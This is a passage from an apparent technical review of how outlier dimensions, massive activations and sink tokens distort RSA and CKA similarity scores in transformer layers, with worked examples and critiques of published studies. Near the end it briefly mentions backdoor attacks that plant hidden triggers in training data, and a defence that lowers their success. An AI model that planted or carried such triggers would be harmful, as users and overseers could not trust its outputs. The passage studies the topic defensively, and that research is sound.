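The constant cancels out of the difference on the right, leaving squared Euclidean distance over the other 767 dimensions. A researcher who chose cosine distance to ignore differences in vector length would no longer be ignoring them.

The distortion is greater when a dimension has both a large mean and a large variance, like dimension 667 of XLNet. If the outlier in our example has a mean of 180 and its variance stays at 1000, CKA does not change. Cosine distance does, because a larger value on the outlier pulls the vector towards the outlier's axis and shrinks the angle that the other dimensions create. By the same small-angle approximation, this effect changes a pair's cosine distance by about 25% of its average, whereas differences in the other 767 dimensions change it by about 5%. The outlier therefore accounts for roughly 96% of the variance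 in the distances.

Centring every dimension before computing the cosines removes the effect of the outlier dimension's mean but not of its variance. Two inputs on the same side of that mean still tend to get a positive cosine, and two on opposite sides a negative one.

Correlation distance subtracts the mean of each vector's own coordinates, not the mean of each dimension across inputs, so it doesn't remove the constant. The constant raises the mean it subtracts by only 180/768, or about 0.23, and is therefore still close to 180 afterwards. In a scatter plot of one input against another, with one point per dimension, 767 points form a round cloud near the origin and a single point sits at (180, 180). That point alone gives every pair of inputs a correlation of about 0.98.

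### Removing dimensions from real layers

Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much a few dimensions determine the entries of such a table in real transformers. They took 85,000 tokens from Wikipedia articles, sampled 500,000 pairs and computed the cosine similarity of each pair. Then they removed the dimensions that contributed most to the average cosine and computed the similarities again. They compared the two sets using r², the share of the variance in the original similarities that the new ones explained.

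| Layer | r² after removing one dimension | r² after removing three |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.967 | 0.352 |

When one dimension is removed from the last layer of XLNet, the other 767 explain less than 3% of the variation in the original cosine similarities. In GPT-2, the remaining dimensions still explain much of the variation after one is removed, but not after three. When a layer has several outliers, the others can still dominate the similarities after the first is removed, so a test that removes only one dimension may miss the problem. In the input embeddings of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, the remaining dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in every test. The same was true of Word2vec, an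 older method that gives each word a single fixed vector.

They also removed five dimensions, but in every transformer layer the reported values match those for removing three, to three decimal places. This is probably a copying error, so the results for five are uninformative.

The effect also depends on the distance measure. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the test with Euclidean distance, this time removing the dimensions with the highest variance. For BERT, r² after one removal was 0.434 in layer 11 and 0.990 in layer 12, far above the cosine values. This is most likely because BERT's leading dimension has a mean large enough to affect the angles but too little variance to determine the distances, especially in the last layer. Euclidean distance can still be distorted by a few dimensions, as in layer 9 of GPT-2, where r² was 0.990 after one removal and 0.002 after three. The Euclidean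 results for RoBERTa and XLNet can't be used for comparison because they are identical to the cosine results in every layer, which again suggests a copying error.

These experiments measure similarities between tokens in a single layer, not RSA scores between two models. Those scores would also depend on whether the second model has outliers and whether they agree with the first model's. We can still work out the case where a second model's cosine similarities exactly match those computed from XLNet's last layer without the dominant dimension, using the other 767 of its 768 dimensions. Pearson RSA between that model and the full XLNet layer would have a magnitude of only about 0.17, the square root of 0.028.

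All four transformers date from 2018 or 2019. Macocco and colleagues found outlier dimensions in newer models too, but did not measure how much those dimensions control pairwise similarities.

### The formal links between RSA and CKA

The equality between RSA and CKA derived above requires normal activations. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, proved a link that holds for any activations, provided we add a centring step to RSA. The proof starts from the relation between squared distances and the entries of the Gram matrix:

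Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

The first term is constant along row i, and the second is constant down column j. Double-centring the table, which means subtracting its row and column means and adding back the overall mean, removes both terms and leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix. The cosine between two double-centred tables of squared distances is exactly linear CKA, because the factors of −2 cancel.

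The toy layers from the first section show how much the centring matters. Their squared distances are 5, 2 and 5 in layer X, and 5, 5 and 2 in layer Y. From these same six numbers we get three different scores:

| How we compare the tables | Score |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | −0.50 |
| Cosine without centring | 0.83 |
| Cosine after double-centring (linear CKA) | 0.70 |

Pearson correlation subtracts one overall mean from the distances. Double-centring also adjusts for each input's average distance to the others, and it keeps the diagonal of the table, which is no longer zero after centring.

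Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, arrived at CKA by correcting for the fact that distances in a table are not independent. If noise makes one input's activation vector unusual, all of its distances tend to grow together. With equal, independent noise and no true differences between the inputs, two distances that share an input have a correlation of 0.25. Diedrichsen and colleagues whitened the distances, which makes their errors uncorrelated and equally variable, and then took the cosine between the whitened tables. For ordinary squared distances and independent noise, this cosine is also exactly linear CKA. In simulations based on three brain-imaging experiments, whitening made it easier to identify which of several models had generated the data.

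Both links lead to linear CKA, so neither protects RSA from outlier dimensions. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* uses this equivalence to extend its CKA results to RSA, but only to the centred version.

We can extend Williams's result to cosine distance. The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors of length 1 is twice their cosine distance, so centred RSA with cosine distance equals linear CKA computed after scaling every input's vector to length 1. Because the scaling comes before the centring, a large mean can do harm that centring cannot undo. If an outlier makes up most of a vector's length, scaling divides all the other coordinates by roughly the outlier's value. The same holds for correlation distance after we subtract each vector's own mean. There is no such result for Spearman correlation, which Williams sets aside as difficult to analyse.

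### Why the uncentred cosine is hard to read

Some papers define RSA as the cosine between two tables of squared distances, without subtracting the mean. Squared distances are never negative, so this score can be high even when the layers have nothing in common. Williams gives an example with three inputs in which CKA is 0 and this score is about 1/3.

The problem grows with the number of dimensions, because distances in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly equal. Two unrelated layers, each with 768 independent normal dimensions of variance 1, would have an uncentred score of 0.997. Raising the variance of one dimension in each layer to 1000 would lower the score to 0.61, because these outliers make the distances less equal. The Pearson correlation would be 0 in both cases.

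This floor affects an argument in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), which describes a method that trains networks to solve a task while penalizing similarity to earlier solutions. A network could avoid the penalty by keeping its old representation and adding high-variance noise in unused dimensions. The paper shows that such noise can drive linear CKA towards zero as the number of inputs grows, and concludes that the uncentred cosine version of RSA falls even faster.

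The RSA conclusion does not follow from the paper's formula. Once the noise dominates, the formula gives the average squared distance in the original representation divided by the root mean square of those squared distances. This ratio does not shrink as we add inputs. It is about 0.58 if the original representation has one normal dimension and 0.91 if it has ten with equal variance. Pearson correlation would fall towards zero, as intended, because it subtracts the average distance.

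Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend a cosine when the distances are estimated by cross-validation, which multiplies measurements from separate repetitions so that noise does not inflate the result. A distance of zero is then meaningful, and subtracting the mean would discard that meaning. They note that most models often score close to 1 on the whitened version of this cosine, and suggest comparing each model with a baseline that predicts equal distances between all inputs.

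### When RSA misleads without an outlier dimension

A feature can dominate the distances even if it is spread over many dimensions of ordinary variance. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), networks trained on data where an easy feature was highly predictive were much more similar under RSA than networks trained on data where that feature was a poor predictor. The paper suggests that an easy feature may dominate the score even when the network also represents another feature.

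*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* tested this more directly by training networks to report two features each, in different combinations of easy and hard, and comparing them using Euclidean distance and Pearson correlation. A network that computed a hard feature could look more similar to one that computed only easy, linear features than to another that computed the same kind of hard feature, which is the opposite of what we would expect. Cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results. The networks were small and the tasks artificial, but the experiment shows that dropping the largest coordinate would not always be enough, since the dominant direction need not line up with any single coordinate.

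Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe an error that comes from the choice of inputs, not from variance. They compared two systems that transform the same inputs by different rules, one based on Euclidean distance and the other on angle. For a set of birds and bicycles, inputs that were close together also happened to lie at similar angles, and the two systems' tables were highly correlated by the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall (another rank-based measure) correlations. For dogs and aeroplanes, distance and angle no longer matched in this way, and the correlation was low. Standardizing every dimension of both systems could not rule out this kind of error.

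## Is the cause a few dimensions or a few inputs?

A dominant principal component can come from one dimension that varies widely over all the inputs, or from a few inputs with very large activations. Both affect CKA in the same way, but they need different remedies. Removing the dimension can fix the first problem, but it won't fix the second if those inputs have extreme activations on every dimension. Removing a few inputs won't fix the first problem, because the dimension varies just as widely over the rest. Massive activations in transformers combine the two problems, since they occur in fixed dimensions but on only a few tokens.

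We can tell whether the cause is a few dimensions or a few inputs by looking at u₁, the list of the inputs' coordinates on the first principal component, rescaled to length 1. Its squared entries add up to 1, so each one is an input's share of the component's variance. With 1,000 inputs, if the component comes from a normally distributed outlier dimension, the average share is 0.1% and the largest is around 1%. If it comes from one extreme input, that input's share is 99.9%.

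### What happens when some inputs move

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how linear CKA changes when a group of inputs moves together. Take a centred layer X and make a copy in which a subset S of the inputs stays in place, while all the others shift by a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, CKA between the layer and its copy tends to

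CKA → [ρ / (1 − ρ)] · [‖mean of S‖² / average ‖x‖²] · √P

Here ρ is the fraction of inputs that stayed in place. The middle term compares the squared distance between the average input in S and the layer's overall average with the squared distance between a typical single input and that same overall average. P is the participation ratio of the original layer.

The direction of the shift does not appear in the formula. When c is large, the copy's leading component records only whether an input moved. CKA then measures how much of the original layer's variation follows the split between moved and unmoved inputs, which is very little for most splits.

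If S contains a single input, that input is an outlier, because after centring, moving everything else away from it is equivalent to moving it away from everything else. The term ρ/(1 − ρ) becomes 1/(n − 1). With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 50 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the average, the limit is about 0.0007, even though the two layers agree perfectly on the other 9,999 inputs.

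To test the theorem, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional unit cube and another 10,000 from a second cube just beside it. They then moved the second cube in a random direction. The arrangement of points within each cube stayed the same, but CKA with the original data soon fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for these cubes. By our calculation, a shift of only 3.3 units, about a quarter of the typical distance between two points in the same cube, has as much weight in CKA as all the original variation.

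Their more realistic test used the activations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, taken just before the output of a nine-layer image network. When they moved a whole class in a direction that kept the classes separable, CKA quickly dropped to about 0, even though one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image could also lower the score, but Davari and colleagues acknowledge that the image had to move relatively far. Their plot for this test extends to a distance of 5,000, compared with 50 for the cubes.

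We can estimate the distance from the component formula. One moved input accounts for half of the sum of squared variances when its distance reaches

√(n / √P)

times that of a typical input. For 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 50, this is about 38. Few photographs would be that extreme in an ordinary network, so the single-point result is a weak argument against using CKA on images. The requirement falls with fewer inputs. With 128 inputs and a participation ratio of 10, a factor of 6.4 is enough.

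A few inputs can raise CKA as well as lower it. In another experiment, Davari and colleagues retrained the image network to make all its layers look similar under CKA while preserving its outputs. Accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. In the network's last hidden layer, some images from one class had moved far from all the others, although the training objective included nothing about outlying inputs.

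### Dominant images and block structure

Large image networks can develop dominant inputs without anyone intending it. A heatmap of the CKA between every pair of layers in such a network often shows a block structure, a square of near-maximal similarity among many consecutive layers. Nguyen and colleagues traced this structure to a minority of images.

They projected each CIFAR-10 test image onto the first principal component of layers inside the block. Most projections were small, but some were orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one training run of a 164-layer network, the images with the largest projections all had blue backgrounds. In another run, which differed only in its random seed, they had white backgrounds. Within each network, the same images dominated throughout the block, so its layers shared a leading component. The dominant images changed between seeds, and the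 similarity between the two networks' blocks was low.

Removing the most dominant 10% of images from the comparison eliminated the block structure in all three training runs examined. In one run, removing 1% was enough. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a pattern that appeared to describe how the network processes all of them depended on 100 to 1,000 of them.

Nguyen and colleagues also confirmed that background colour was responsible. They filled each entire image with the colour of its top-left pixel. A network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds responded even more strongly to solid blue, but much less to solid white. The network whose dominant images had white backgrounds showed the opposite pattern.

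They conclude that the block structure reflects a real, simple property of the data. This seems right, but it doesn't make the CKA score a good summary of the layers. When they trained networks with a penalty on any first principal component that held more than 20% of the variance, the block structure disappeared with no loss of accuracy, so the component that had determined the CKA scores was evidently not necessary for the networks' performance.

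Removing the first principal component before computing CKA also weakened the block structure substantially, even though a group of inputs caused it. So if a score changes when we remove a direction, we can't conclude that the problem lies in the dimensions.

### Sink tokens as outlying rows

Nguyen and colleagues left open how dominant inputs appear in language models. When each row of the activation matrix is a token, the obvious candidates are the sink tokens that carry massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports where these activations occur in several models. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur in dimensions 2100 and 4743, and only on the first token of a text. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also occur on some common words, such as "and" and "of". A researcher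 who excludes only the first token may therefore leave other outlying rows in the data.

Dimensions with massive activations are different from those with large values on many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues used an earlier definition of outlier dimensions, based on how often a dimension exceeds a fixed size, and found ten in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None had massive activations, so a layer can have both problems at once.

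The massive values hardly depend on the text, so they carry almost no information about it. Over 100 texts, the largest in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6. The model still relies on these values as constants. Replacing them with their averages left its predictions almost unchanged, but setting them to zero raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729.

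The rest of the first token's vector is similarly uninformative. Shi and colleagues found that its length and direction in Qwen3-4B stay nearly the same across inputs and through the layers after the massive activations appear. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that the vector at the first position converges to a common direction within two transformer blocks, even without the special token that usually marks the beginning of a text.

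If every row were the first token of a different text, the massive values would be nearly constant and centring would remove most of them. The trouble arises when sink tokens and ordinary tokens are rows of the same matrix. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower bound for this case. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens' vectors. Before centring, the leading direction accounts for at least

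M + αR

of the total M + R, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. In the middle layers of the models they tested, the αR term was small and the first token accounted for nearly all of the leading direction.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause directly in LLaMA3-8B, where the first token's vector is normally about 100 times as long as the others. In a text of 128 tokens, that vector accounts for at least 98.7% of the total squared length. When they removed the first layer's feed-forward contribution to that token, its vector stayed within twice the length of the others and the variance no longer collapsed into a single direction.

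### One sink among 128 tokens

We can estimate how a sink affects CKA from the activation magnitudes in LLaMA2-13B. At the hidden state that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured, the two massive activations have absolute values of 1,264 and 781, while the median absolute value is 0.4. If the ordinary activations are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 0.6. With 5,120 dimensions per layer, an ordinary token's vector has a length of about 43, while the sink's is about 1,486.

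The sink's vector is therefore about 35 times as long as the others, well above the factor of 6.4 at which one input in 128 can dominate. After centring, it accounts for 90% of the variance.

Suppose two layers both contain this sink, but their other 127 tokens are arranged so differently that CKA computed on those tokens alone is 0. If those tokens have a participation ratio of 10, CKA over all 128 tokens is 0.999. With the lowest possible participation ratio, 1, it is still 0.988.

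The massive values can be in different dimensions of the two layers, because CKA compares the similarities between inputs. With one sink token, the leading component of each layer mainly separates that token's row from the rest, so the two components correlate almost perfectly whatever the layers represent. By contrast, outlier dimensions that vary over all the inputs push the score towards 1 only if their values correlate between the layers.

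If only one of the layers contains the sink, the score falls instead. This can happen when we compare an early layer with one after the massive activations appear. If the other 127 tokens are arranged identically in both layers, again with a participation ratio of 10, CKA is about 0.06.

Adding more texts does not dilute the effect, since each text has its own sink. Longer texts dilute it, but slowly. If we extend the text to 4,096 tokens and keep everything else the same, two layers that share only the sink still have a CKA of 0.46.

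*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a direct test of how much the first token matters. It reports the first principal component's share of the variance with and without the tokens at the start of each text, for texts of up to 128 tokens:

| Model | All tokens | Without first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |

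In GPT-2, the first tokens make up little more than 1% of the rows but create nearly all of the dominant component. In the two Pythia models, a dominant component remains after excluding the first tokens. It could come from dimensions that vary over all tokens, or from massive activations on later tokens such as full stops. Excluding special tokens as well made no difference, but this test can't distinguish between the two explanations because ordinary punctuation doesn't count as special.

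The choice of position can also matter when the first token isn't involved. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) found that dimension 788 of Llama-3.1 holds 32% of the variance at positions inside the text. At the token just before the model gives its decision, however, the participation ratio was about 10 without standardization and 14 with it. An outlier check over all positions would have raised a false alarm about the position under study.

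### Averaging over tokens

Many studies average the token vectors of each text so that a row represents a word or a sentence, which puts a fraction of the sink into every row. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found this problem while debugging a comparison of language models. After averaging over all tokens, almost any two words, even pairs chosen at random, had a cosine similarity near 1.000 because a single early token's activation dominated the average. The study then excluded position 0 from every average for the language models that read text from left to right.

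For example, with the LLaMA2-13B magnitudes, the average vectors of two unrelated three-token texts have a cosine similarity of about 0.997 if each text starts with a sink.

CKA is less vulnerable to this effect. If every text had the same number of tokens, the averaged sink would be almost constant, and centring would remove most of it. But when texts differ in length, averaging divides the sink by different numbers. In LLaMA2-13B, a massive activation of 1,264 would contribute about 20 to the average of a 64-token text and about 5 to that of a 256-token text, while ordinary activations are around 0.4. Averaging therefore turns an outlying row into an outlier dimension whose values depend on text length.

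Two layers with massive activations could then look similar because both reflect text length. Cárdenas Piepereit did not test this, but excluding the sink before averaging would prevent it.

### Do recent studies include the first token?

Practice varies, and papers do not always give enough detail to tell whether the cause is a few dimensions or a few inputs. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, recommend CKA over the cosine similarity of averaged vectors because the latter rises with text length. They computed CKA between English sentences and their French or German translations in Mistral-7B, with the tokens that appear in both sentences as rows. The average score was 0.9997 for both language pairs. They interpret this as evidence of real, near-maximal convergence between languages.

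The paper does not state whether the first token is among the rows. *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral-7B puts massive activations on the first full stop, or on the beginning-of-text token if there is one. Either could easily count as a token shared by a sentence and its translation. A sink in both sets of rows would be enough to produce a score this close to 1, but Mitra and Kumar did not report a test without sink tokens, so we don't know whether this happened. The score could also come from real convergence or from the upward bias of ordinary CKA, which can matter here because they required only three shared tokens per sentence pair.

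In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) used CKA across tokens to study system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's message. For each of 100 queries, they compared a model's token activations with and without a given system prompt. They counted a layer as changed if its average CKA fell below 0.95. In their main set of 14 models, persona instructions changed an average of 50.3% of layers, while safety instructions changed only 7.3%. They concluded that safety instructions have a shallow effect.

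They also do not say whether they include the first token of the sequence. If they did, and it had massive activations like those in our 128-token example, the score in the affected layers would stay at or above 0.95 however the prompt changed the other tokens. Their results don't clearly show this effect. Llama and Qwen models both have massive activations, but prompts changed 64.2% of layers in LLaMA-3.1-70B and 20.1% in Qwen-2.5-72B. Repeating the comparison without sink tokens would show whether the contrast between persona and safety instructions depends on those tokens.

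*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) is one of two other studies that describe their rows more fully. It stacks the vectors from all valid non-padding positions, which would include the first token. However, it takes activations from 11 places inside each layer, some of them directly after normalization. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain that normalization in these models rescales every token's vector to the same length, apart from the effect of learned weights. A sink can still point in an unusual direction there, but it can no longer be 35 times as long as the other vectors. The risk of distortion is greater where no normalization has been applied.

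*What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with a smaller model trained to imitate it. It averages over all non-padding positions in texts of 64 to 256 tokens, so the sink's contribution to the average would vary by a factor of four across that range. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-2 has massive activations only on the first token, so repeating the comparison without that token would be straightforward.

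### Drop inputs, drop dimensions, compare

To find the cause of a suspicious score, we can recompute it twice. First, we keep all the dimensions and drop the inputs with the largest shares of the first component in either layer. In language models, the dropped inputs should include any token with massive activations, wherever it occurs in the text. If the rows are averages over tokens, we have to drop these tokens before averaging. Second, we restore the inputs and drop the highest-variance dimensions in each layer.

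Three invented cases show how the results differ. In each, the two layers share only the outlier, and without it their CKA would be 0. The first is the 768-dimension example from earlier sections, and the second is the 128-token example. The third uses the same 128 tokens but spreads the sink's length evenly over all 5,120 dimensions.

| Source of the dominant component | Original CKA | Without the extreme inputs | Without the extreme dimensions |
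|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension, all inputs | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Two dimensions, one input | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| All dimensions, one input | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 |

In the top row, we dropped the 1% of inputs with the most extreme values on the outlier dimension. This only reduces that dimension's variance from 1000 to about 925, so the score barely changes. In the other two rows, we dropped the single sink. When we dropped dimensions, we removed one in the top row and two in the others.

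If neither test changes the score, the two layers may really be similar, the dominant direction may be spread over many inputs and many dimensions, or we may have removed too few outliers. Dropping the same number of randomly chosen inputs or dimensions gives a baseline for how much the score changes from removal alone.

Researchers have tried parts of this procedure. *LastOPD* (2026), a study of training one language model to imitate another, computed CKA between the layers of the two models, then repeated the calculation without the 1% of dimensions with the largest average absolute activations. This tests how much those dimensions influence CKA. But the average was taken over all tokens, so it can be large because of a few extreme tokens or because of moderately large values on all of them. Distinguishing these two cases would require repeating the calculation without sink tokens.

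When both tests lower the score, as they do for massive activations, it is usually better to drop the sink tokens than the dimensions. A sink token's vector is almost the same for every text, so dropping it loses little information, whereas dropping a dimension also discards its values on all the ordinary tokens. It is harder to justify dropping the dominant images that Nguyen and colleagues found, because they are ordinary members of the test set. Reporting the score both with and without such images is more informative than choosing one.

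## Can layer similarity maps of transformers be trusted?

Layer similarity maps of transformers usually show the CKA between every pair of layers. They often contain long stretches of layers that look nearly identical, with sharp edges between the stretches. Researchers have interpreted these stretches as stages of processing, or as redundant layers that a smaller model could do without. An outlier dimension that appears in one layer and vanishes in a later one can produce the same pattern.

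### How a residual connection carries an outlier

A transformer layer does not replace its input. It computes an update and adds it to what it received:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + f(xₗ)

Because transformers have residual connections, a very large value that one layer writes into a dimension stays there until a later layer adds a value of similar size and opposite sign.

Outliers also survive later updates better than ordinary values do. Suppose seven layers in a row each add unrelated values of variance 1 to every dimension. The squared correlation between a dimension's first and last versions is then 1000/1007, or 0.993, if it started with variance 1000, but only 1/8 if it started with variance 1.

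In BERT and RoBERTa, the normalization after each residual addition recreates the outlier, though it could in principle shrink it. Puccetti and colleagues note that the unusually large normalization parameters sit in the same dimension across a model's layers, so each layer stretches that dimension again. Kovaleva and colleagues found that the distortion in BERT did not come from the input embeddings, and that activations became fairly uniform once they removed the outlier parameters.

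An invented 12-layer model illustrates how a high-variance dimension can distort a layer similarity map. Each layer has 768 dimensions, each with variance 1. Each dimension's correlation with itself is 0.9 between adjacent layers and is multiplied by 0.9 for each additional layer of separation. In layers 4 to 11, one dimension also has an outlier component with variance 1000, whose values are the same in all eight layers.

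| Layers compared | CKA without the outlier | CKA with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 (outlier appears) | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| 4 and 11 (both have it) | 0.23 | 0.999 |
| 11 and 12 (outlier vanishes) | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| 3 and 12 (neither has it) | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The outlier splits the map into three groups: layers 1 to 3, layers 4 to 11, and layer 12 alone. Without it, similarity would fade smoothly with distance from the diagonal, because every layer changes the representation by the same amount. A sink token with massive activations from layer 4 to layer 11 would have much the same effect if it were one of the rows.

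Real outliers follow a similar pattern across layers. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that extreme values in layer outputs arise in shallow layers, persist through the middle layers and diminish in the final ones. In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified the blocks that add and cancel massive activations, which are in layers 7, 35 and 36. A similarity map of this model that included the first token would probably have edges at those layers regardless of what happened to the other tokens. The last layer can also have its own outliers, like those Macocco and colleagues counted.

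### A shared direction or a shared representation?

Layers 4 and 11 score 0.999 because they share a direction that holds most of their variance, and the map is correct when read as evidence of that shared direction. We can't conclude from the score that the two layers arrange the inputs alike in other respects, or that they do interchangeable work. In the example, the other 767 dimensions have a CKA of only 0.23.

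How much we can learn from a block in the map depends on what the dominant direction shared by its layers represents. That direction might separate the answers the model has to choose between, or it might only separate the first token from the rest. CKA can be equally high in both cases, so to distinguish them we need either a second map computed without that direction or a test of what the layers do.

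Some published maps have the three-part shape of our example. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, computed one for Pythia-6.9b on the Pile, a large text collection. The first three layers formed one group, the final layer stood alone, and the layers in between formed another group. Pythia-1.4b also had an early group of three layers. Outliers would produce boundaries in roughly these places, because the first principal component of Pythia-1.4b is far stronger at layers 3 and 12 than in the final block.

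Brown and colleagues used an estimator that corrects for having few inputs but doesn't change the weight of high-variance components. They don't describe removing outliers. The matching positions make outliers a plausible cause of the groups, but confirming this would require a map computed without the outliers.

*CAST* (2025), a study of what transformer layers do, draws a stronger conclusion from a similar three-part pattern. Its maps use CKA with a Gaussian function of distance, and it takes the clear boundaries between early, middle and late layers as confirmation that the three phases perform fundamentally different operations. The boundaries alone can't establish this, because distances are just as sensitive to a high-variance dimension as inner products are. In our example, apart from one coordinate, the layers on either side of a boundary differ no more than any other neighbouring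 layers.

### Clusters in fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT

A layer similarity map is easier to trust when it comes with a test of the model's behaviour. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) fine-tuned three language encoders, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, on twelve language understanding tasks. They compared layers using only the classification token, which sits at the start of each text and whose final activation feeds the output layer that predicts the answer. Each row of the activation matrix therefore came from a different text.

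In almost every fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT model, the layers split into an early and a late cluster, with high CKA within each cluster and low CKA between them. When ALBERT was fine-tuned on one of the tasks, the split came after about 10 of its 24 layers. Before fine-tuning, CKA in the same model only declined gradually with the distance between layers. ELECTRA had no clear clusters on most tasks. Phang and colleagues inferred that the late layers of RoBERTa and ALBERT contribute little to the task.

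They did not standardize or remove any dimensions, but their choice of rows gives some protection against distortion. Every row represents the same token in the same position, so the rows don't mix sink tokens with ordinary ones. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of RoBERTa, before any fine-tuning, two tokens at the first position have an average cosine similarity above 0.99. Most of each vector is therefore common to all texts. Centring removes this shared part, but a dimension that varies from text to text could still dominate the similarity score.

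The dominant direction here is probably the one that encodes the answer. Fine-tuning trains the model to separate the possible answers at this token, and for a task with two answers a single direction is enough. Any two layers that both strongly separate the answers will have a high CKA, whatever their other dimensions contain. This would explain why ALBERT's clusters appeared only after fine-tuning, and why its late layers were similar across two fine-tuning runs with different random restarts. In image networks, by contrast, the dominant components changed with the seed. Phang and colleagues did not examine which directions dominated, so this explanation is a guess.

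They did test their inference about the late layers by passing an intermediate layer's activations straight to the output layer, with no further training. For RoBERTa fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative, discarding the top four layers lowered the score only from 96.1 to 95.5. ELECTRA, which lacked the clusters, did extremely poorly when they discarded almost any number of layers. In a smaller experiment on RoBERTa, skipping several late layers in a row often made little difference, whereas skipping only the first layer could seriously hurt performance.

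These results support the claim about the task independently of the map. They don't show that the late layers are alike in general, because an output layer that chooses between two answers depends only on the direction that separates them. It would work equally well if the layers had changed everything else.

### Change points in Llama 2

Researchers have also used sharp drops in a map to locate important layers. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*. They averaged the CKA between each layer and its neighbours, using the last token of each text. In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, this average dropped between layers 8 and 14 and changed little after layer 15.

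Liu and colleagues then tested whether layers with low average CKA with their neighbours mattered most in later fine-tuning. They fine-tuned five models on five datasets each, put small groups of the original layers back into the fine-tuned models, and measured the resulting loss. The lower a layer's CKA with its neighbours had been before fine-tuning, the greater the loss from undoing that layer's fine-tuning, with rank correlations from −0.51 to −0.97.

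To find out what caused the drops in CKA, they compared the leading principal components of neighbouring layers using CCA, which does not weight them by variance. The first component was nearly the same from layer to layer. The top three together followed the CKA profile closely in most cases:

| Dataset | Correlation with CKA profile, 7B chat model | Correlation with CKA profile, 13B chat model |
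|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Dolly | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| BoolQ | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.87 | 0.93 |

For the 7B model on Alpaca, using four components instead of three raised the correlation to 0.79. In the example Liu and colleagues plot, the resemblance to CKA disappeared with ten components. They conclude that shifts in the second and third components account for most of the change, and that these components help the model move from a rationale to a conclusion.

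The correlations are less informative than they look because CKA weights components by their variance. We would expect its profile to follow a few leading components whether or not they have any special role. The result for ten components suggests that the other components changed in a different pattern, which CKA barely reflected.

Liu and colleagues centred the activations but did not standardize them, and they did not report whether any of the three components lies along a single dimension. We would expect an outlier carried by the residual connection to produce a first component that stays the same from layer to layer. However, CKA would have stayed close to 1 if that component had held nearly all the variance, so the drop in CKA is evidence against complete domination by one outlier. Comparing last tokens also excludes most attention sinks, although in Llama-2-7B a final full stop can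 still be a sink if it is the first full stop in the text.

There is better evidence that the low-CKA layers matter: freezing them during fine-tuning reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks by up to 40%. In these attacks, an attacker plants a hidden trigger in the training data. The result shows that the CKA profile can pick out useful layers, but it doesn't confirm the explanation in terms of rationales and conclusions. A first check would be to measure how much of each component's weight falls on a single dimension.

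### Choosing which layers to remove

Several compression methods treat high similarity between layers as a sign of redundancy. *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) uses CKA between layer outputs to study which layers can be merged, again with centring but no standardization. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026) also allows non-adjacent layers to be grouped.

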